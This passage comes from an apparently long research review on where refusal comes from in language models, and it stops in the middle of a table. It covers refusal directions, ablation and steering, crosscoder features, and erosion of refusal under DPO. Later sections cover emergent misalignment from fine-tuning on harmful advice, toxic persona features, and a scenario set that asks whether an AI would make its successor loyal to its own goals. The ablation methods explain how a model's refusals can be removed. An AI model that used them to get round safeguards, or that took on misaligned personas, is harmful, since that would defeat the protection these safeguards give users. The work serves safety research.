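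Neuwinger and colleagues also trained base models on their safety data alone, which is better evidence of cause. The data pairs harmful requests with refusals and a similar number of harmless requests with helpful answers. Training cut Llama's harmful answers on AyaRT from 19.8% to 0.9%. On XSTest, the trained model complied with none of the unsafe prompts and refused only 1.2% of the safe ones. This kind of training is therefore enough to make a base model refuse selectively. The researchers did not train a comparison model on ordinary conversations without refusals, so part of the effect could come from learning to answer as an assistant.

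The stage at which refusal appears varies between models and between tests. On OR-Bench, almost all of the change in Apertus-8B came during SFT, while most of the change in OLMo-3 came later. But on XSTest, the SFT version of OLMo-3 already complied with none of the unsafe prompts, and the share of safe prompts it refused fell from 10.4% to 3.2% by the end of chat training. SFT may be enough for clear cases, with later stages adjusting which borderline prompts the model refuses.

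### The refusal direction across the OLMo 2 checkpoints

Labunets looked for the same change inside the smallest OLMo 2 model. He gave every checkpoint 60 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and used a separate model to judge which replies were refusals. At each layer he computed the harmful-minus-harmless direction, then ablated it and recorded how much the refusal rate fell.

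The base model rarely refused, and ablation made almost no difference. The SFT checkpoint and all later ones refused nearly every request. Ablation lowered the refusal rate at the SFT checkpoint, so by then the model had a direction that its refusals depended on. The drop was considerably larger after DPO and stayed larger through RLVR.

The direction changed little after SFT. At every layer, the SFT direction pointed almost the same way as the finished chat model's, and the two vectors had similar lengths. The base model's direction was not closely aligned with the chat model's. DPO therefore seems to have made refusal depend more on a direction that was already in place. This may be because the SFT model had a second mechanism for refusal that DPO weakened, but the experiment doesn't test this. Labunets does not attribute the change to any one stage, since the checkpoints differ in other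 ways too.

Ablation can only remove refusals that a model already produces, which limits what the base-model result can show. If a model refuses 5% of requests, ablation can lower that rate by at most 5 points, even if the model has a direction that would produce refusals when strengthened. Only steering the base model could reveal such a direction. Labunets also took his activations at the point in the chat format where the assistant's reply would begin, which is unfamiliar to a base model. He acknowledges that the base model may have other refusal mechanisms that his method missed. His study covers one small model and one way of estimating the direction.

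### How similar refusals could produce a single direction

Labunets also proposes a reason why refusal training would produce one dominant direction. When a developer trains a model to refuse, the first token of the refusal has to become more probable. Call that token $r$. At the last layer, the model scores each token $k$ in its vocabulary by comparing the activation with an output vector $w_k$, and it turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. The training loss for the first token is $-\log p_r$, and its gradient with respect to the activation is

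$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

The sum is the prediction term, an average of all the output vectors weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. Training lowers the loss by moving the activation opposite to $g$, towards the refusal token's vector and away from the vectors of the tokens the model was likely to write.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "I" with output vector (1, 0) and "Sure" with output vector (0, 1). Before training, the model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 and "Sure" 0.9. The prediction term is (0.1, 0.9), so $g$ is (−0.9, 0.9), and training pushes the activation along (0.9, −0.9). As "I" becomes more likely, the push shrinks towards zero.

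Requests about poison, fraud and hacking have little in common as text. But if every refusal opens with "I", training on each one pushes the activation towards the same output vector, and those pushes add up. The prediction term can disrupt this if the model's predictions before training were very different for each request.

To measure how concentrated the openings are, Labunets uses the stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively occupies and gives less weight to the weaker ones. He represents each refusal's first token as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that token's column. For $N$ refusals, of which $c_k$ begin with token $k$, the stable rank of this matrix is

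$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

If 100 refusals all begin with the same token, the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. If 50 begin with one token and two other tokens begin 25 each, it is 100/50 = 2, despite the three different openings. Four equally common opening tokens give 100/25 = 4. Refusals that begin "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" may share the first token "I", so a dataset can have a lower stable rank than its wording suggests.

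The formula describes the training targets, but training changes activations only indirectly, through the weights, so Labunets measured how they move. Starting from the finished chat model, he took one very small training step on a single example, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the weights. He did this for sets of 60 harmful requests with three kinds of target: refusals, compliant answers and random English words. In a middle layer, steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards the other two targets moved them the opposite way. The movements towards refusals had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, close to that of the differences between harmful requests and the average for harmless ones.

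The main axis of movement only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56 in the middle layer. A larger problem is that the model had already learned to refuse, so a small step towards refusal would tend to use its existing refusal mechanism, wherever that came from. Repeating the measurement on the base model would better test how the direction first forms.

In another experiment, Labunets trained copies of the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals that began with between 1 and 16 different first tokens. He stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank in the resulting activations, most clearly in the middle and late layers. The runs differed only in these openings and the number of training steps, so this is fairly direct evidence that the wording of refusals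 shapes their internal form, although it comes from a chat model learning to refuse something new.

The gradient argument explains why the updates would point in similar directions, but not how the model comes to refuse some requests and not others. Training on refusals alone could make it refuse everything. Training on helpful answers to harmless requests counteracts this, and to fit both kinds of example the network must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It may have learned to do that in pretraining.

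A result from Neuwinger and colleagues fits that possibility. They gave Llama's chat model further safety training in 44 languages, then tested it in 16 others. The rate of harmful answers started at 16.0% in both groups and fell to 2.1% in the new languages and 2.0% in the trained ones. The model seems to have learned to refuse based on the meaning of requests, which it already represented across languages.

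### Features that only the chat model has

If chat training creates the machinery of refusal, some of the chat model's features should have no counterpart in the base model. Unlike the SAE in the GPT-4o study, a crosscoder can look for such features, since it is a form of SAE fitted to both models at once. Each of its features has a single strength $f_j$ at a given token and two directions, one for each model:

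$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature's base direction has a length near zero, the feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the lengths with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

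$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long. The researchers call a feature "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

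They applied this to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and its chat version. The original crosscoder method labelled 3,176 of 73,728 features as chat-only. When the researchers checked how well each of these features' directions explained the base model's activations, they found that 67.1% were not chat-only. The method can make this error because it penalises the total length of the directions, so it can shrink a base direction to zero even when the base model uses the feature. It can also rebuild the same information in the base model from other features.

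They then trained a crosscoder that limits how many features can be active and puts no penalty on length. It had 134 chat-only features, only one of which failed the check, and 62,373 features that the two models shared. On this evidence, chat training leaves most of the model's representations in place and adds or changes relatively few.

Five of the chat-only features that the researchers describe concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, and another on hostile generalisations about race, gender or nationality. A third is active on sensitive questions more generally, such as whether sex should hurt. A fourth becomes active after the model has refused, even if the question was harmless, such as where Paris is.

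The researchers steered the chat model with two of these features and asked it how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions feature, the model said it could not give instructions for making cheese at home because the process requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, it warned against harmful stereotypes. Both times it went on to give some information about cheese, so steering with these features can start a refusal but did not sustain one in this example.

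Minder and colleagues also measured where chat training changes the model's predictions most. The base and chat models' predictions differed more than three times as much at tokens two to ten of an answer as over the whole answer. The researchers ranked 3,176 features by how specific they were to the chat model, added them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the top half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the models at those early tokens, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. This agrees with Labunets's emphasis on how refusals begin, although the measurement also covers ordinary answers and excludes the first token, which is the one his derivation uses.

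Such features would be strong evidence that chat training creates refusal if they were known to be new. But the researchers say their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older one that has become active on different inputs. For example, if the base model had a general feature for danger and chat training made it active on certain requests, the crosscoder might classify it as chat-only.

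The chat format could also make some features seem new, because 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, which have little meaning in a base model. The format is unlikely to explain the harmful-instructions feature, since only about 27% of that feature's activity is on those tokens. The refusal features come from one layer of one small model. The researchers also found chat-only features in two Llama models but did not analyse refusal there.

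### DPO and the influence of late pretraining

DPO seems mainly to make refusal more precise. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, compares a model after SFT with the same model after SFT and DPO. SFT made the model's refusals more fluent. DPO reduced its refusals of harmless prompts to 11%, and it still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The study concludes that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. OLMo-3's refusals of safe XSTest prompts decline after SFT, which fits this account.

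DPO can also bring out differences that began in pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) follows six versions of a model that differ in the last part of their pretraining. After the same SFT, their overall refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests were within a few points of one another. They then diverged under the same DPO recipe. The F statistic, which compares variation between versions with variation between repeated runs of the same version, rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 under DPO. A version labelled "safety" refused harmful requests most consistently.

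This result rules out the most extreme form of the view, that pretraining has no influence on refusal. Chat training may still make a model start refusing, but the same chat training produced different amounts of refusal depending on the pretraining before it. The result also means that two models that refuse equally often after SFT can respond differently to DPO because of differences in their pretraining.

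## The case that refusal is already present in base models

People often turn down requests in writing. Forum moderators refuse to discuss explosives, and strangers reply to questions by saying they don't know. A language model trained to predict such text could learn that certain requests are often refused, well before it sees any example conversations with an AI assistant. Chat training would then make an existing response more frequent and better worded rather than create it.

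### The chat model's direction inside the base model

The refusal-direction paper contains some early evidence for this, in an appendix. Arditi and colleagues wanted to know whether safety training builds the refusal direction from scratch or takes over something the base model already has. They ran four chat models and the corresponding base models on harmful and harmless instructions. They then measured how closely each activation $x$ lined up with the refusal direction $\hat r$ from the chat model:

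$$\cos(x, \hat r) = \frac{x \cdot \hat r}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

The researchers ended each instruction with a line break and took the activation there, rather than at the chat template's tokens, which rarely appear in a base model's training data. Much as in the chat models, the cosine similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

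This result and Labunets's finding that the OLMo 2 base model's own harmful-minus-harmless direction is not closely aligned with the chat model's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Arditi and colleagues compared the base model's activations along the chat model's refusal direction, while Labunets compared the two models' directions with each other. For example, if the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0) and the base model's average activation for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones is (2, 5), harmful requests score higher on the first number, as Arditi and colleagues found. But the cosine between the two directions is only 0.37, because most of the base model's difference lies along the second number, which might represent the topic or tone of the request. The two studies also used different models and measured at different positions.

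According to *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026), individual units tied to refusal in Qwen3 chat models already largely separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base versions.

None of this involves the base model refusing anything. Arditi and colleagues state that base models do not refuse harmful requests, since a base model that receives a question is likely to continue with another question. That is a fair description for bare instructions, which their appendix used, but it may not hold when the prompt looks like a conversation. The direction could also represent harm and have nothing to do with refusal until chat training connects the two, which needs separate tests.

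### Three base models that refuse

Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, in the form of a conversation. The models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The researchers also gave the requests to a chat model built on each base model, which for LLaMA 1 was Vicuna 7B. Like Arditi and colleagues, they identified refusals by stock phrases.

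They had to adapt the prompts to each base model. Qwen worked with the full chat template, but Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so they gave it simpler user and assistant labels. For LLaMA 1, they used Vicuna's format but left out its opening description of a helpful and polite assistant, to avoid instructing the base model how to behave.

On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Many of the refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models closely resembled a chat model's. Phrase matching could have missed refusals worded differently, so 48% may be too low, but it could also have counted answers that apologised and then complied, which would make the figure too high. The researchers also checked completions by hand.

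To look for the mechanism, they then used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat model. Steering the base models with these directions raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88% and also made them refuse harmless requests. The two directions produced broadly similar answers with slightly different wording. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the refusal direction from the base model removed nearly all of its refusals.

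This is much stronger evidence than similar activations. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which compares base and chat models on several behaviours, uses the term "backward transfer" for applying a chat model's direction to a base model. If the transfer succeeds, the base model's later layers can turn that direction into a refusal before any chat training. The ablation result also shows that the refusals the base model produces without steering depend on the same direction.

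Kissane and colleagues also ran the steering test that Labunets did not, and found a mechanism for refusal in all three base models.

They conclude that chat training in Qwen and Gemma mostly strengthens an existing refusal mechanism, though it nearly doubles the average refusal rate. They also warn against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can change a base model's answers considerably.

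### LLaMA 1 and the "incompetent refusal"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began posting its answers online. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, so their pretraining text could have included ChatGPT's refusals. Kissane and colleagues chose LLaMA 1 because its developers had collected all the web pages in its training data before November 2022. The other sources, such as books and code, made up less than a tenth of the data and were unlikely to contain chatbot refusals.

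LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. When the researchers steered LLaMA 1 with its own direction, it often gave what they call an "incompetent refusal", a reply that it doesn't understand the request or can't do it. Kissane and colleagues' best guess is that these refusals come from sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that", which are very common on the web, often because the writer doesn't know the answer.

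Incompetent refusals may belong in the count even though they express no objection to the request. They could still be a response to harm if people online are more likely to say they don't know when a question makes them uncomfortable. A model that had learned this pattern would decline such questions more often without representing any rule against helping.

The interventions also gave mixed results. Steering LLaMA 1 with either direction produced refusals, as in the other models, but ablation did not stop it from refusing. Ablating Vicuna's own direction stopped its refusals, but ablating LLaMA 1's did not, so Vicuna's refusals don't depend on the base model's direction.

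One explanation is that Vicuna's training built a largely new mechanism. Another is that LLaMA 1 refuses through several directions, or through a direction representing incompetence that comparing harmful and harmless requests doesn't capture. The researchers suggest looking for such a direction with other data. They also point out that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes only repeats the instruction. Size can't be the whole reason, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B has one-fourteenth as many parameters and its refusals look much more like a chat model's, so the training data is a more likely cause.

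There is good evidence that the LLaMA 1 base model can refuse, but little evidence that chat training reused the base model's way of refusing.

### Whether base models learned to refuse from chatbots

The clearest results come from Qwen and Gemma, but critics of the study questioned whether these are base models in the usual sense. Qwen's developers wrote in their report on Qwen2, the next generation, that they had used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. They also included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in pretraining, as they had for previous Qwen models, so Qwen 1.5 probably had similar data. This would explain why its base model handled a chat template so easily, since ordinary web pages don't contain one.

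Gemma 2's developers filtered its pretraining text to remove unsafe material. Filtering can raise the proportion of refusals in the text without adding any. Suppose a collection of text contains 100 harmful requests, 80 followed by compliant replies and 20 by refusals. If a filter removes 90% of the compliant replies, 8 remain alongside the 20 refusals. The probability that a model trained on the text would assign to a refusal would then rise from 20% to about 71%.

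Chatbot text has also become more common on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, while the share was low before commercial language models appeared in late 2022 and early 2023. Most of that text is probably not refusals, but there is so much of it that even a small fraction could be enough to teach a base model to refuse. This contamination was less severe when Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained, and it will be worse for any new base model trained on unfiltered web pages.

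Experiments show that the choice of pretraining text can make a base model safer before any chat training. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time against an ordinary base model and 11% of the time against one whose pretraining was designed for safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which lowered the success rate of harmful prompts from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a second version. Both papers measure whether the model produces harmful text, which it can avoid without refusing. They still show that what the objection describes can happen.

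Three results from models with older training data count against the objection. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues also credit Qi and colleagues with the earlier finding that the base version of Llama 2 7B refuses too, even though its data ends in September 2022. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, which was trained on a 2020 dataset called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only simple labels for the user and the assistant.

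These results make it hard to argue that chatbot text is the only source of refusal in base models. However, Pythia's refusal rate was low, its answers were often nonsense, and LLaMA 1's refusals did not depend on a direction it shared with Vicuna. Nobody has yet shown that a base model whose data predates ChatGPT refuses in the style of a chat model and that both models' refusals depend on one shared direction.

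The objection also splits the disagreement into two questions, when a model learns to refuse and what kind of text it learns from. If Qwen learned to refuse from instruction data in pretraining, refusal was still present before chat training began, and a developer who wanted to change it would have to look at the pretraining data. But the model would have learned it from examples of assistants refusing, as the opposing view claims, only earlier. The training stage used to be a fairly good guide to the kind of text a model was learning from, but in recent models it often isn't.

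### Why the OLMo 2 base model barely refuses

OLMo 2 is hard for both sides of this argument to explain. Its developers trained it on recent web text, which presumably included some chatbot answers, yet Labunets found that the smallest OLMo 2 base model barely refuses. The model's size doesn't obviously explain this, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B is about half as large.

The prompt format may be part of the reason. If Labunets gave the base model requests in the chat format, the model had to respond to markers it had hardly seen in pretraining. In the same situation, Gemma 2 9B produced repetition and nonsense, but it refused many requests when the prompt used simpler labels. A count of refusals would have included that nonsense among the failures to refuse.

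*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes Falcon3-7B-Base as a model that does not refuse, and reports that 73% of its outputs were rated unsafe. But according to the paper, much of that output is degenerate continuation, so it doesn't show that the model is complying. The low refusal rates that Neuwinger and colleagues found in base models may not show compliance either.

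Pythia's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 13% to 100% when the researchers added Vicuna's opening description to the prompt, which introduces a chat between a curious user and a helpful, detailed and polite AI assistant. Many of these refusals were incompetent. The description specifies what sort of character is speaking but contains no instruction to refuse. A base model predicts what that character would say, so a character labelled "henchman" would presumably refuse less than one labelled "assistant".

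A rate of 100% could also mean that the longer prompt made Pythia decline every request, including harmless ones. Testing this would require its refusal rate on harmless requests with the same prompt. Without that, the result is better evidence that base-model refusal rates are unstable than that Pythia strongly tends to refuse harmful requests.

The prompt-format explanation for OLMo 2 is plausible but untested. A simple test would be to give the base model Kissane and colleagues' 100 harmful requests with plain labels, along with harmless requests for comparison. If OLMo 2 still rarely refused, the instruction data in Qwen's pretraining would become a better explanation of the difference. If it refused a third or half of the harmful requests, Labunets's result would be better evidence about the chat format than about what pretraining teaches.

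### How the end of pretraining affects whether refusal lasts

Pretraining could also influence refusal without making the base model refuse. The July 2026 study *Similar Models Learn Differently* tests this with a controlled experiment, which avoids comparing models whose training differs in many ways at once.

The researchers started from an OLMo 2 model with about one billion parameters that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source: general web text, filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and values, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO.

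After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy refused 88.2%. The DPO data rewarded general helpfulness and did not target safety, so refusal declined as a side effect. The researchers call this decline erosion:

$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{after}}$$

The refusal rate $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. A model may end with a high refusal rate because it started with a high one or because it lost little, and measuring erosion distinguishes these cases.

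The safety copy lost less than the web copy. The same difference appeared with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems in place of DPO, and with DPO on a Pythia model of similar size.

| Model and later training | Refusal lost, web copy (points) | Refusal lost, safety copy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo 2, reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
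| OLMo 2, reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia, DPO | 25.3 | 10.5 |

In both arithmetic experiments, the two copies learned the task equally well, so learning less does not explain why the safety copy kept its refusals. The Pythia comparison is harder to interpret because its two copies had different refusal rates after SFT.

The order of the data also mattered. The researchers gave two more copies the same filtered web text and safety text in opposite orders. Averaged over the three test sets, refusal fell by about 21 points in the copy given the safety text last and by about 36 points in the copy given it first.

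The text about norms and values contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, which suggests that the safety text did not work by supplying phrases for the model to repeat. The researchers think practice with harmful scenarios and critiques prepares the model for what SFT teaches in a way that stock refusals do not. They have not found the internal change responsible. When they measured activations along a refusal direction, the safety and web copies did not clearly differ.

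This is evidence that pretraining affects refusal, but it doesn't show that the base model already refuses. The researchers say that SFT installed the refusals, and the final pretraining text changed how well they survived. The safety copy also refused more borderline requests that were safe, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

The effect also shrinks the more pretraining a model has already had. With the same 500 million tokens of safety text, the protection fell from 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint to 3.0 at 504 billion, where the variation between runs was larger than the effect. At 4 trillion tokens it was about 0.5. The effect seems to depend on the safety text's share of training, since 50 million tokens, or about 0.1%, still had a clear effect at the earliest checkpoint. For a model that had already seen 4 trillion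 tokens, 0.1% would be 4 billion tokens, eight times as much as the researchers used. It is unknown whether that would restore the effect in a fully pretrained model.

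## Whether text about villains produces the misaligned persona features

The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o responds most strongly to speech by cruel or dishonest characters, but that doesn't show that GPT-4o learned the feature from such characters. Wang and colleagues found these passages by running the trained model on web text and noting where the feature was most active. A feature learned from abusive forum posts would probably also activate on a villain in a novel, because the two use similar language. They also used a different collection of text to fit the SAE. They write only that a model "may learn" misaligned personas during pretraining.

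If villains in pretraining text produce the misaligned persona features, a model pretrained on text with far fewer villains should have weaker versions of those features, and training it on bad advice should misalign it less. Some researchers have looked for the documents that produce the features, and others have changed the text a model is trained on.

### The documents that activate the features

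In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and another on good answers about the same subject. Comparing the two copies removes changes caused by the subject alone. The copies trained on harmful answers had misalignment rates between 17% and 35%.

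They picked about 30 SAE features per model from those that differed most between the copies, mainly ones whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or mockery. They then steered the well-behaved copies with each feature. Of the 126 features, 25 made a model misaligned. The strongest, a Gemma 3 feature for jailbreak personas, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training in the same model. Features picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect.

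To find out what kind of text these features correspond to, the researchers took one million web documents from Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, with equal numbers from 24 topics. The four models' own pretraining data is not public, so this collection is a stand-in. They scored each document $y$ on each of 23 features by averaging the feature's activity over the document's tokens:

$$Z_i(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t a_i(y_t)$$

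Here $a_i(y_t)$ is the activity of feature $i$ at token $t$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The average tends to be higher for documents that keep a feature active throughout than for documents where only a single word activates it strongly.

Some of the highest-ranked documents describe fictional villains, often on fan sites. Others concern domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who present harm as self-defence. Features related to sarcasm activate on irony, mockery and cynical criticism on many subjects, and for some features no single topic accounts for more than 10% of the top documents. Blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morality are especially common.

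These features therefore activate on more than text about villains. A victim's account of abuse describes a cruel person without speaking in that person's voice or approving of the cruelty. Because the topics were sampled equally, the ranking also can't show how much of each kind of text the models read.

Vetter and colleagues reason that features present before the harmful fine-tuning must come from pretraining. But all four models had also gone through chat training by then. For Llama and Qwen, they used SAEs that Arditi and Chen had trained on chat models, so a feature for jailbreak personas could partly reflect jailbreak attempts in the chat training data. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is correlational and does not establish that any document helped create a feature.

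Influence functions come closer to answering the causal question because they estimate how a model would change if a given training example counted for more or less. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies an approximation of this method to fine-tuning data and finds that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the most damaging ones vary from model to model. A similar analysis of pretraining text would be better evidence of where the features come from than a ranking by activation, but it would have to cover far more data.

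### Fine-tuning on the documents

Vetter and colleagues next tested whether the documents they had found could make a model misaligned. They first fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for each of its features. The target feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight cases it was among the 200 features whose activity rose most. Training on other web text might also make some of these features more active, so a comparison with training on random documents would make this result easier to interpret.

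For a fuller test, the researchers chose one feature from each of Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama and took the 50,000 documents ranked highest for each feature. Language models scored the documents for quality and for how far they normalised harmful behaviour, then wrote a question that each document could answer. The researchers kept the 1,000 best question-document pairs for each feature. Average feature activity falls by a factor of 3 to 15 between the top 1,000 documents and the top 30,000, so some of the documents they kept may activate the feature only weakly.

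They made two main versions of this data. For the reformatted version, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, advertisements and other web clutter, with instructions to keep the original content, tone and meaning. For the synthetic version, the same model wrote a new question and answer, using each document only as a starting point. They also made both versions from random documents. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 after training on 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model.

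| Training data for Gemma 3 | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatted, documents chosen by feature | 4.58 | 32.08 |
| Reformatted, random documents | 1.67 | 37.08 |
| Synthetic, documents chosen by feature | 10.42 | 9.58 |
| Synthetic, random documents | 3.96 | 8.75 |

The 4.58% in the first row is the highest rate of misaligned answers that any model reached with the reformatted documents. Up to 83% of Llama's answers were incoherent after training on the same kind of data. Training on the raw documents gave even worse results, and the output often looked like a web page. The synthetic pairs also worked across models. After training on pairs made from the documents for Gemma 3's feature, Gemma 2 gave 10.83% misaligned answers and 5% incoherent ones. Both misalignment rates are well below the 25% to 35% that harmful advice produced in Gemma 3.

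The contrast between human and synthetic text is not clear-cut. Only coherent answers can count as misaligned, so when a model rambles, fewer of its answers can count. Among Gemma 3's coherent answers, about 7% were misaligned after training on the reformatted documents and about 12% after training on the synthetic pairs. At the lowest learning rate, the rates among all answers were 2.50% and 2.08%, so the synthetic pairs did not produce more misalignment. They did under stronger training, where human text made the model incoherent.

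In the synthetic version, the odds of a misaligned answer across the two Gemma models and two learning rates were 2.32 times as high with the chosen documents as with random ones (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). The odds are the number of misaligned answers divided by the number of other answers. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant by itself. Vetter and colleagues warn against reading too much into the statistics, because each result comes from one trained model that answered the same eight questions many times.

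The paper concludes that the chosen content contributes more than the format and phrasing do. This holds for Gemma 3, where random documents account for 3.96 of the 10.42 percentage points, but not for Gemma 2, where they account for 3.75 of 6.25. The chosen documents were also screened for harmful content, while all 1,100 random documents were used in training or evaluation without screening. Some of the difference could therefore come from harmful content in general rather than from text that activates the feature. In the reformatted version, the chosen documents did better than random ones in Gemma 3 but worse in Gemma 2 and Llama at the same settings, so there is no sign of a reliable effect.

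### Format, machine phrasing or an existing character

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning binds a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role instead of teaching the model a new one. A description of a villain does little to connect that character with the assistant, but an answer in which the assistant itself recommends manipulating a friend connects them directly, so 1,000 such answers could be enough. The same results would follow if emergent misalignment simply required a question-and-answer format, or if text written by another model changed models more easily.

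The evidence for format is the most direct. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of the training data the same and changed its form. For example, they turned insecure code into advice, and a question about the assistant's taste in music into a request for code that returns its favourite kind. The code versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. Training on advice may carry over more easily to questions about a model's wishes and opinions, because those questions are more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

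In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on bad answers for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. A fan page about a tyrant shares a subject with the question of what the assistant would do as ruler of the world, but describing a character is a different task from answering that question.

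Li and colleagues also challenge the persona explanation. For 822 user prompts, they measured the distance between each prompt's activation in the original model and the average activation of the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average got more evil answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. This pattern did not appear when they used a prompt to tell a model to be evil. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona.

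That conclusion rules out the simplest form of binding, in which the assistant becomes a villain on every subject. Training could still attach a persona to the assistant only for requests that resemble the training examples. But this weaker form of binding is hard to distinguish from an effect of format, because data that shows the assistant behaving badly has to consist of the assistant's answers.

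When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers written by people, it rambled, and the toxic persona feature showed little activity. Format can't easily explain this, because that data also consisted of questions and answers. The model's coherence began to decline after only 5 to 10 training steps. The models that Vetter and colleagues trained on web documents lost coherence similarly. One possible reason is that a chat model assigns low probability to human wording, so training changes its style first and damages its coherence before it has much effect on character. A person's bad answer may also be merely careless, which makes it weaker evidence of a malicious speaker than thousands of consistently harmful answers.

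Human text can still strengthen a problem a model already has. A helpful-only version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users before any further fine-tuning, and training on harmless human data made it do so more often.

Some evidence therefore supports the idea that machine phrasing matters, but the tests are indirect. The reformatted documents had already passed through GPT-4o-mini, so light editing by a model is not enough to produce the effect. The reinforcement learning experiments with o3-mini show that a model doesn't need to copy another model's wording, but o3-mini's own answers were still machine-written. A better test would compare harmful answers written by people with machine-written answers of the same length and content.

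Format probably explains much of the difference between the documents and the synthetic pairs, and machine phrasing may explain some of the rest. Binding is compatible with both explanations, but these experiments can't show where the persona came from. Even if training on 1,000 villain documents clearly failed to misalign a model, millions of them could still have formed the persona during pretraining.

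### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data across four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer text. The first model used the data unchanged. For the second, they used a list of keywords to remove most discussion of AI, which cut about 9% of the web documents. The third and fourth used unfiltered data with an extra 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

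The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, such as whether an AI should make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios from articles, and the researchers used a separate set of scenarios from textbooks to test whether the effect generalised. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when told in the prompt that it was an AI.

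| Pretraining data | Base, articles (%) | Base, textbooks (%) | Chat, articles (%) | Chat, textbooks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
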